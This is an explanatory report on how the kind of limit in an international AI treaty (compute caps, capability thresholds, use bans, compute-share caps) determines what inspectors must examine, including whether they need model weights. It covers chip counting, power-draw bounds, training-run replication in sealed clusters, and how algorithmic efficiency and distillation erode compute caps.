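# How the type of limit in an AI treaty determines whether inspectors need model weights

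## What a treaty can limit and what inspectors can examine

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would commit states to limits on how they and the companies in their territory build or use AI systems. A state that keeps to these limits while a rival ignores them could fall behind, so most proposals include verification, in which inspectors from another state or an international organisation check that the parties comply. No treaty with such inspections exists. The United States and China have only a dialogue so far. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they expect to use it to exchange practices for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

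A treaty could limit the computation that goes into an AI model, the model's abilities, or what people do with it. That choice largely determines what inspectors have to examine, and whether they have to examine the model at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that describe enforcement or verification measures in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than humans.

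### Weights, training, inference and FLOP

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with an input. In a language model, the program turns text into numbers, passes these through the weights layer by layer, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training sets the weights. The computer compares the model's prediction with the text that came next, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later training, known as post-training, adjusts the same weights for particular tasks or styles of answering.

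Training produces a model's weights, and nobody can learn what the model does by reading them. Scher and colleagues write that modern systems have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, and that no one can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. An inspector who had the weights would therefore still have to run the model to find out what it can do.

Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough chips can do this, and can also train the model further, for instance to remove its safeguards.

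Training is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The most powerful models of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). Dividing a training run's total FLOP by the chips' combined speed, in FLOP per second, gives the time it takes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the draft treaty uses for its definitions. Sixteen H100s at full speed reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and would need about two years for 10^24. Scher and colleagues therefore pair their cap on training with a rule that any cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, must be in a monitored facility, so that a forbidden training run on smaller, unmonitored clusters would be too slow to be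 worth starting.

### Why owners guard weights more closely than addresses

Some large data centres can already be located from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The search covered only large and visible facilities.

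Model weights are a file that a developer may have spent months and a great deal of money to produce. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research institute RAND, classes weights and algorithms as AI developers' core intellectual property, because possessing them brings a direct economic benefit and perhaps one day a strategic one. The paper had not yet been formally peer reviewed. A competitor gains much less from knowing where the chips are. An enemy could use the locations to pick targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

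A leak of weights is also hard to reverse. Chips are physical objects that a state can count, seize or switch off, whereas a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. Scher and colleagues concede the point for models whose developers have already published the weights: their draft would restrict large modifications to such models, because stopping people from using them is not feasible. (For these models secrecy is no obstacle to inspection, though an inspector would still have to establish that the published file is the one in use.)

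The contrast is one of degree. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a group of independent scientists who advise the United Nations, cautions in *Verification of Frontier AI* that even basic facts about location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic secrets. A state may therefore object even to an inspector who only counts chips.

### Three sample clauses

The following clauses are simplified, but each is close to something that a government, a company or a research group has proposed.

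- Compute limit: "No party shall train, or allow anyone in its territory to train, a model with more than 10^24 FLOP."
- Capability limit: "No party shall put into use, inside a company or outside it, a model that scores above an agreed mark on agreed tests of how far it helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons."
- Use or behaviour ban: "No party shall use AI to order an attack without a human decision, or operate an AI system that enters computers without their owners' permission."

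The compute clause follows Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues. They chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly less than the compute used to train models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 (about 3×10^24 FLOP). They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They used compute as a stand-in because negotiators can define it and inspectors can measure it.

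The capability clause adapts a threshold that the AI company Anthropic set for itself, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to obtain and use such weapons. Two rival states would need a test and a number in place of "significantly", which a company can interpret for itself. Few thresholds in this field are numerical. The same evaluation gave Anthropic 25% for how far it had defined its thresholds quantitatively, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds the thresholds in governments' and companies' commitments largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

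The last clause joins two prohibitions that need to be treated separately later. The first is a use ban, which limits what people may use AI for, whatever the model. The nearest real example is from November 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. The second prohibition is a behaviour ban, which covers what an AI system does or would do, including things its operator never asked for.

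A treaty can address the same risk with different types of limit. For example, a treaty meant to prevent cyber attacks could cap the training of large models, limit their capabilities by setting a maximum score on hacking tests, or ban the attacks themselves. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), capability limits dominate the international debate on "red lines" for AI, and developers would have to show that a model lacks the dangerous ability before it reaches the market.

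### Rules on models, data and code

Baker and colleagues argue that most of the inspection work is the same for all these clauses, because many rules about AI amount to rules about three things: the models, the data that go into and come out of them, and the code that trains them. For example, a developer could violate an order to halt work on a dangerous model by training it further, which would create a new model with higher performance and a suspect history, or by continuing to deploy it, which would create new outputs. Either violation would leave evidence in the models or data.

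Each sample clause can likewise be restated as a rule on models or data. The compute clause is a rule on the model's design and the quantity of training data, because these determine how much computation a training run uses. The capability clause is a rule on a property of the finished model. The use ban is a rule on deployment data, meaning the inputs people send and the outputs they get back. The behaviour ban also concerns outputs, but it becomes a rule on the model itself if it covers what a system would do as well as what it has done. In every case, inspectors must first find out which models, data and code the inspected party actually used, and can then run whatever test the rule requires.

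This translation works only for measurable properties. The RAND paper describes finding a measurable rule that achieves the political aim as an unsolved problem, since a model may score below the agreed mark and still be dangerous. The scheme largely excludes rules about a company's network security or ownership, as well as small-scale activity, because the paper deals with work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Some acts that a use or behaviour ban would forbid need far less computation.

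### Four checks

Baker and colleagues' approach to verifying that a party's large-scale AI work obeys a rule starts with declarations. Each organisation with large computing clusters reports which clusters it owns and what it did with them. For example, a company might declare one training run of 5×10^23 FLOP. Inspectors then have four claims to confirm.

1. The declaration is truthful. The company really carried out that run, with that code and those data, and did not pass off a run of 3×10^24 FLOP as a smaller one.
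2. The declared work obeys the rule. Under the compute clause this is a comparison of two numbers. Under the capability clause someone has to test the resulting model.
3. The known data centres did nothing else of any size. If the declared run accounts for only half of what the chips could have done in the period, the company must explain the other half.
4. There are no hidden data centres, and no large scattered stocks of chips that could do the work of one.

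If all declared work complies and no undeclared work exists, then all the work complies. A cheat therefore needs to defeat only one check and will pick the one where detection is least likely, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check. The paper acknowledges a gap in this reasoning, which is that a violator could combine a little undeclared work at a known site with a little at a hidden one, each too small to count as a breach. It suggests leaving a margin by setting the threshold for each check below the treaty's figure, for example at half.

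The wording of the limit most clearly affects how inspectors check that declared work complies with it. Locating data centres is much the same job whatever the treaty forbids. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, divide verification along similar lines, into locating chips, showing that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the results of model tests are authentic. Authentic here means that the weights tested are the same weights that the party trained or deployed.

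In full, these checks would require declarations to include model weights, training data, usage data and code, though agreements that make narrower claims could drop or simplify some of the checks. Baker and colleagues want the declarations to pass through technology that lets a machine check the material without any inspector seeing it, so that a model could be examined without an outsider obtaining it.

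### A scale of contact with a model

The scale below names the arrangements in between and ranks them by how much people outside the owner's organisation get to learn or hold. This is separate from the depth of the test, because an automated test in a sealed cluster may use every weight in the model and still report only one word.

| Contact | What the inspector receives | What "inspectors need the weights" means here |
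|---|---|---|
| None | Chip counts, power readings, records of computing work | Nothing; the phrase is false |
| Fingerprint | A short code computed from the weights file | The owner must compute the code from the real file |
| Query access | The model's answers to chosen inputs | The owner must run the model for the inspector |
| Automated tests in a sealed cluster | An agreed small result, such as pass or fail | The owner must load a copy onto computers that both sides have secured |
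| Access to internals | Weights, intermediate computations, or the means to alter the model | People from outside must look inside the model |
| A copy taken away | The file | Someone outside must possess the model |

A fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file of any length using a public formula. Changing one weight changes the code, and nobody can feasibly recover the weights from it. An inspector who records a model's fingerprint on the day of a test can check a year later whether the party still uses the same file. The fingerprint does not show what the model can do, and it is useless if the owner computed it from the wrong file.

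The first level of actual examination is query access, where inspectors send the model prompts and see its answers while the weights stay on the owner's machines. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. The owner can make the test more revealing by switching off safety filters or supplying a version of the model that does not refuse requests, while still sharing only its answers. But if the owner also releases the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, an evaluator may be able to work out details of the model's size and design.

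In a sealed cluster, the weights leave the owner's sole control, but no person receives them. Both sides inspect the computers and the test program beforehand, and the permitted output is too small to contain the model.

With access to a model's internals, human evaluators may examine its intermediate computations or retrain it to see what more it could do. Charnock and colleagues expect such access to uncover dangerous abilities that questions alone would miss, but also to create more opportunities for tampering and theft. Inspectors need not have their own copy of the model, since an interface on the owner's system can offer some of these tools without releasing the weights. Baker and colleagues even mention physically isolating volunteer human auditors so that they cannot pass on what they learn.

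Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mainly limits computation, but it also requires parties to hand over copies of their models. Inspectors at a training site may not remove data or storage devices. For permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP, however, the party must on request give the treaty's technical body the final model and checkpoints of it, which are copies of the weights saved during training. This lets the body watch for worrying abilities or behaviour and order a pause.

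## Limits on training compute: what chips and records can show

A compute limit can restrict how many chips a party owns or what it does with them. Limits on use require inspectors to prove much more. Four sample clauses show the range, and their figures are only examples.

- Ownership cap: "No party shall own AI chips with a combined speed of more than 10^20 FLOP per second."
- Run cap: "No party shall spend more than 10^27 FLOP on training any one model."
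- Ban on large runs: "No party shall train new models on a large scale. Models that already exist may stay in use."
- Share cap: "No developer shall spend more than 20% of its computation on making AI more capable."

None of these clauses depends on what a finished model can do, so inspectors don't need to test one. To check a run cap, and sometimes a ban, a machine may have to load model weights and repeat some of the computation, but no inspector has to read the weights.

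### Counting chips

An ownership cap applies however the chips are used. In Appendix B.2 of their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues conclude that inspectors could ask each party to declare its computing clusters and then check only that no large cluster is missing from the list. Inspectors would not have to confirm any training run or ask how the chips were used during the year, as they would for every other clause above.

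Chips are easier to count than the other ingredients of AI. They are specialised, and thousands of them fill a building, whereas a dataset or an algorithm fits on a disk. A few companies also control production. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the chips. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and track it to its data centre.

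Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are, and searching for data centres in satellite images works only above a certain size. In one test, a classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but missed every smaller one in its sample. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this is a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

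The count is therefore accurate enough for high caps but not for low ones. An overlooked site of 5,000 chips makes little difference if a treaty allows each party 100,000, but it holds five times the allowance if the treaty allows only 1,000. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so a limit of a few dozen AI chips would also oblige inspectors to watch the market for gaming hardware.

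An ownership cap leaves the owner free to use every permitted chip for training. How much training that allows is a matter of arithmetic.

### Two estimates of training compute

Inspectors can estimate the size of a training run from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, for each other or for repairs. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (about that of an H100), and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They reach 10^24 FLOP after 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

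The same site takes 42 minutes to reach 10^22 FLOP, 29 days to reach 10^25 and almost eight years to reach 10^27. All three compute levels are thresholds in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Outright prohibitions start at 10^24 FLOP in one proposal, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two more, so the strictest and the most permissive differ by a factor of a thousand.

The other estimate starts from the model and its training data:

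training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, for this purpose, the model's weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^12, or slightly more than 10^24 FLOP. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and then only that fraction counts.)

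Inspectors can compare the training compute a company declares with the amount its chips could have performed. Suppose a company declares a run of 5×10^23 FLOP, based on its model's size and data. The example site would need about 35 hours for that run. If the chips ran at the same rate for nearly nine days, they could have performed 3×10^24 FLOP, and the company would have to explain about a week of additional computing.

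Utilisation is the least certain number in the comparison. An inspector who assumes 30% when the site achieves 50% will underestimate the run's compute by two-fifths. Baker and colleagues regard counting chip-hours as a largely solved problem, but they list predicting the best utilisation a given cluster could reach on a given job as an open one.

### Measuring a run and ruling one out

Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, the example site could train continuously for years without exceeding it. At a much larger site, inspectors would have to measure each run closely enough to tell a lawful run of 9×10^26 FLOP from an unlawful one of 1.1×10^27. They would also have to decide which jobs belong to the same run, since a developer might stop training, change the data and continue from a saved copy of the model.

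A ban on large training runs sets the limit so low that a big site would exceed it within days. Precise measurement therefore matters less. Inspectors mainly have to establish whether the site is training anything substantial, and a site that only runs existing models complies.

Baker and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the work of verifying rules that forbid some kind of AI development. Once inspectors know how much of a party's computation goes into development, they can confine the detailed checks to that part. Cloud companies could sort their customers' jobs into categories that inspectors can verify. Manufacturers could also lock some chips into fixed groups that are impractical for training a large model. Both methods depend on distinguishing training from other computation.

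### Telling training from inference

The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers both the amount of computation and its allocation verifiable today or in the near future. That seems fair for the amount, meaning how many chips there are and how fast they run. Allocation is harder to verify because the same chip can do training or other work.

Inspectors would naturally start with a data centre's own records, which show which program ran on which chips, for how long and with what data. These can help distinguish training from inference, because a training job reads a large dataset and repeatedly saves new versions of the weights, while an inference job does not change them. But the company under inspection writes these records, so inspectors need to compare them with something the company did not write.

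Traffic between chips is one possible sign of training. In training, many chips work on different batches of data and must constantly share the resulting adjustments to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of adjustments comes to 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. In inference, most of what enters and leaves a server rack is text. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes several possible checks based on this difference. The fast cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes per second. Governments could require companies to replace them with connections that run at internet speeds, or install simple devices that confirm each rack's traffic stays below about 100 kilobytes per second.

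Inference could apparently continue under such a limit. The essay divides Google's figure of 480 trillion tokens processed in a month among an estimated 3 million H100-equivalents, which gives about 20 kilobytes per second for a rack equivalent to 100 H100s. At 100 kilobytes per second, the 200 gigabytes of adjustments from a single training step would take 23 days to leave the rack. Developers can compress what they send and share it less often, so these figures do not prove that training would stop. The essay estimates that governments could install the speed limits securely within a year. It leaves open whether the whole set of checks would work at short notice, although a later note is more hopeful.

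A network tap is a device on a cable that copies the traffic passing through it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to compute a fingerprint of everything that crosses. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints, and the company keeps the data. If inspectors later ask about a particular fingerprint, the company must produce the matching data for a check in a protected facility.

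Inspectors would need to request relatively few records. If a company has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random requests will turn up at least one false record with 96% probability, however much traffic the site handles. So far the device exists only as a specification. Its designers expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Taps at the edge of a site record only what goes in and comes out. A job that stays inside leaves no trace on them until someone moves its results out.

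The distinction between training and inference is becoming less useful. Developers increasingly have a model produce text or attempt tasks, then train on the results. Producing the text is technically inference, but its only purpose is to make a better model. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* separates inference that serves customers from inference inside a training programme, and warns that growth in customer inference could undermine rules based on training compute. Baker and colleagues consider a simple division into training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study. A run cap would at least have to state whether text that a model generates for its own training counts towards the total.

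In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya (2026) expects that checking only a model's total FLOP, or only the ratio of training to inference, will not be enough to stop secret development. His system would instead capture evidence that identifies each pass through a model, along with the hardware and the time. Inspectors could use that evidence to check almost any rule a treaty might contain, but collecting it would require far more machinery than a chip count. Negotiators who want only a ban on large training runs may find it excessive.

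### What power readings can exclude

Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the power supply should give inspectors a check on total computation that company records cannot distort. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much additional computation the meter reading fails to rule out, assuming that nobody can tamper with the meter and that the declared job really ran. They express this amount, β, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the period at its top speed.

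Inspectors can't get an exact count of operations by dividing an energy reading by a fixed amount of energy per operation, because that amount varies. On the Nvidia A100 chip that Kimpson and colleagues measured, it ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the number format and less on the data. Within a single 16-bit format, it still ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so a thousand joules could power about 4.6×10^14 operations or about twice as many. The chip's power draw without any declared work also varied, from 63 to 96 watts.

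When inspectors have only the meter and a confirmed number format, the additional work that the reading cannot exclude is at most 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in the whole period (β ≤ 1.16). The fraction can exceed one because capacity is measured in the declared format, and the chip is faster in some others. This upper limit is cautious because it combines the least favourable value of every unknown, and perhaps no real job can reach all of them together. But a direct test showed that a β of at least 0.41 is physically possible.

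More information lowers the limit. The table gives the values Kimpson and colleagues calculated as they added conditions one at a time. The right-hand columns apply each value to the example site, whose 10,000 chips could perform 3.2×10^26 operations in a year at top speed.

| What inspectors know or assume, cumulatively | β at most | Operations not excluded in a year | Equivalent in runs of 10^24 |
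|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used; number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3.7×10^26 | about 370 |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 1.1×10^26 | about 110 |
| Any undeclared work costs as much per operation as the language-model components tested | 0.071 | 2.2×10^25 | about 22 |
| The chip was already loaded with work, so a cold chip's idle power does not apply | 0.059 | 1.9×10^25 | about 19 |

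Even under the strictest conditions, a year of readings at this one site would leave room for about nineteen forbidden runs of 10^24 FLOP. The allowance grows by one such run every twenty days. Reading the meter more often would not change that, because a training run can continue from one reading to the next.

Inspectors can fully benefit from repeating the declared work only if they know the clock speed at which the chips ran, and no deployable method yet provides this. Without it, β stays at about one, according to the paper. Its lowest figure also depends on undeclared work resembling two components of one language model.

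The figures for the site are rough. Kimpson and colleagues tested one type of chip and give no bound for a whole facility, so multiplying by 10,000 goes beyond what they measured. Some of the operations that a meter fails to rule out would also not be useful for training. Still, power readings alone could support a 10^24 ban at a site this size only if the estimate were too high by a factor of at least nineteen.

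With a cap of 10^27, the same readings look much better, because 1.9×10^25 is less than a fiftieth of the cap. Baker and colleagues point out more generally that the threshold's size relative to all the computation under inspection matters, since a small fraction of that total can fall within the margin of error. A ban with a low threshold is easy to apply to any job inspectors can see, but ruling out hidden jobs above the threshold requires very accurate accounting.

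Kimpson and colleagues studied how much computation took place, but not what kind. The pattern of power use over time might help identify the kind, since training repeats the same steps at regular intervals, but they did not test this.

### Why a machine may need to load the weights

Inspectors can confirm that a training run took place as declared by having a small part of it repeated. Rerunning the training from one saved checkpoint, with the same code and data, should produce the next checkpoint. Cankaya's system and the protocol in *Verde* (2025) both rely on repeating selected work. A check that combines elements of both could go as follows.

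1. During training, the company computes a fingerprint of each checkpoint, of the code and of each batch of data, and gives the fingerprints to the inspectors.
2. After the run, the inspectors choose a few stretches at random.
3. For each stretch, the company loads the starting checkpoint, the code and the data into a sealed cluster.
4. The cluster repeats the training steps and computes a fingerprint of the weights that result.
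5. The inspectors learn whether this fingerprint matches the one recorded during training.

In the third step, the cluster uses all of the model's weights, but the inspectors see only whether the results match. On the scale of contact with a model, this is an automated test in a sealed cluster, and a compute limit requires nothing deeper. How far each side can trust such a cluster is a separate problem. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three ways to repeat the work confidentially. The company can do it inside an enclosure that the inspectors control, the inspectors can do it inside one that the company controls, or the company can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents.

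Having a model's weights would not help inspectors measure its training compute. They could estimate the number of parameters from the file's size, but compute also depends on the number of training tokens, which the file does not record. Two models of the same size may have taken very different amounts of compute to train.

Repeating a small sample of a training run takes few chips. One per cent of a 10^24 FLOP run is 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in about eighteen days at 40% utilisation. If the two sides disagree about the result, the method in *Verde* narrows the dispute to a single training step and then to a single operation within it. A referee needs to compute only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

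Comparing fingerprints works only if the repeated steps give exactly the same weights, and in ordinary AI computing they often do not. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can give a slightly different sum, and many chips vary the order to save time. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles for inference and judge that developers can remove each of them, for instance by fixing the random choices in the program and repeating whole batches instead of single requests. They point out that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. They leave open the harder problem of how to recognise code and data designed to pass a partial repetition.

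A match shows that the declared steps happened, and inspectors can calculate from those steps how much computation the declared run used. It cannot rule out other computation at the site, so inspectors still need chip-hours, taps and power readings to check for that.

Some ways of enforcing a ban on large training runs don't require model weights. If inspectors remove the fast cables between chips or lock chips into small groups, they can rule out most large-scale training without rerunning any of the site's computation. The weights are needed if inspectors want proof that a site's output came from inference. Inspectors would sample requests and answers, and a sealed cluster would run the declared model on those requests to check whether it gives the same answers.

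Much of this equipment does not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs purpose-built hardware in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues expect that parties could get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress. They suggest that whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could provide some assurance in the meantime with little preparation, though nobody knows how much assurance. These sources could help because a large training run needs many people who would know about it.

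### The MIRI draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI comes closest to a ban on large runs. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also lists a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. At the example site, a company would need permission for any run longer than 42 minutes. It could train an existing model further for up to about seven hours, or a new one for just under three days.

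Besides DeepSeek-V3, the ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 (about 4×10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI (about 5×10^24). Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more damage than one that is too low. Others may weigh those harms differently, since the draft would also stop a good deal of harmless work.

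At a monitored site, inspectors would first determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. They would initially have continuous physical access to the chips, while the coalition behind the treaty develops tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that would allow more kinds of work with fewer inspections. If inspectors cannot confirm what chips are doing, the operator must switch them off, and the inspectors verify that they stay off. This fallback avoids most of the problems with utilisation and energy per operation, because a chip without power computes nothing, but it is expensive for the owner.

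Inspectors do not need to obtain any model to check the draft's compute limit, so negotiators could drop the duty to hand over copies of permitted models without weakening the check on FLOP. The draft also restricts some AI research, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute.

### Limiting the share of computation that improves AI

A share cap lets a company keep all its chips and use them at full capacity, but limits the share of computation that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) is the most detailed published version. In its example, a company without a cap devotes 66% of its computation to improving AI. With the cap, that share falls to 20%, and the share that serves customers rises to 51%.

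Under this scheme, each company would log all the work its chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). For research jobs, the log would identify the job's owner, code and datasets, and link to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For inference, it would record which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the output was later used in training. It would also include a transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company stores no data. The log would identify the model by a name such as "m5-mini", and the company would not supply the weights.

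AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by purpose. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it improves what AI can do at all, even if it also makes AI safer. This covers experiments with algorithms and data, training more capable models, and using AI internally for either. It also covers customer conversations that the company later trains on, which make up 2% of computation in their example. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the share of computation used for each purpose, with descriptions of perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects that it had not classed as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the figures.

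The weights would add almost nothing here. Inspectors need to know what a job was for, and they can't tell from a finished model whether an earlier experiment was meant to make it more capable or to test its safeguards. Code, data and conversations can show this, though not always clearly. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that there are many borderline cases. A company close to its limit would have a strong incentive to classify those cases in its own favour.

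They also concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but claim that additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computation, the method could misclassify about 7.6×10^24 FLOP a year at the example site, assuming its usual 40% utilisation. That error is tolerable for a rule meant to shift a company from 66% to 20%, but far too large for a ban at 10^24 FLOP.

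Dean and Larsen have in mind disclosures by AI companies, first under California's frontier AI law and later through channels that carry real liability, such as financial reports. Others have suggested extending similar rules internationally. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes requirements on how American companies allocate their computing power, and recommends moving from domestic to international limits as early as feasible. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors could identify the jobs that use the most computing power and audit whether they are being used to automate AI research.

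Between rival states, a share cap could be more intrusive than a cap on training runs, even though inspectors would not need the weights. A sealed cluster can repeat a training step and report a match without anyone understanding the program, but judging what the program was for requires a person or an AI system that both sides trust to read it. Research code contains algorithms that developers guard almost as closely as the weights, and transcripts contain what customers asked.

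## What a compute limit leaves unchecked

A compute limit restricts how much arithmetic goes into training a model, in the hope of restricting what the model can do, but within months a newer model can do more with less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports that the Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP to train, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier and took roughly ten times as much. The MIRI draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited training the older, weaker model but allowed training its successor.

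A state can obey a compute cap and still hold a model the treaty was meant to prevent. It could use better algorithms, train a small model on a large one's outputs, improve a model after its main training run, or obtain finished weights from someone else.

### More ability from the same compute

Researchers measure training efficiency by how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If a new method halves that amount, a developer can stay within the same compute limit and train a model that would previously have needed twice the limit. Better training data raises efficiency just as better algorithms do, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay giving its author's own views, suggests that data may account for most of the efficiency gain.

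The best-known estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is a gain of about 3× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6×, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6×. MIRI's figure of 16× to 60× is for catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls once somebody has reached it.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Uncertainty | Time until 10^24 FLOP buys what 10^26 buys now |
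|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.2 years |
| Mostly the main training run, from benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× | 2.6 years |
| All training, the Epoch AI essay's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2 years |
| Catch-up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around an overall guess of 20× | 13 to 20 months |

The last column is simple arithmetic from the central figures. It uses 10^26 FLOP because the largest training runs have probably passed that level.

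MIRI's catch-up estimate uses an index that combines ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels on the index, the post identifies the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them over time. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16× a year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement gives 60×. Individual lines range from about 2× to almost 30,000×, which led one commenter to call the method unreliable. The post and the commenter still made similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8×10^24 FLOP to train. The post predicted that a year later a model could match it with about 1.9×10^23 FLOP, and the commenter predicted 3×10^23. Both figures are well below the draft treaty's cap.

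Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency improves threefold each year. After two years, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 9×10^24 FLOP when the treaty was signed. That is more than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, all of which the cap would have prohibited. If efficiency improved sixfold each year instead, the equivalent would be 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

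These sums assume that efficiency would keep improving at the same pace under a cap. A cap would probably slow the gains, but nobody knows by how much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to two changes: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes save more in larger runs, so part of the measured progress came from yearly growth in training compute, which a cap would end. However, the paper's experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and it extrapolates from them to 10^23. The Epoch AI essay also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger runs.

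Chip counts and FLOP totals look the same whether a run uses old methods or new ones. Training code and data can reveal an unfamiliar method, and the draft treaty requires parties to show both for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Even then, inspectors would have to test the model to learn how capable it is, because they could not work that out from the code.

### Small models trained on large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. Such figures usually exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

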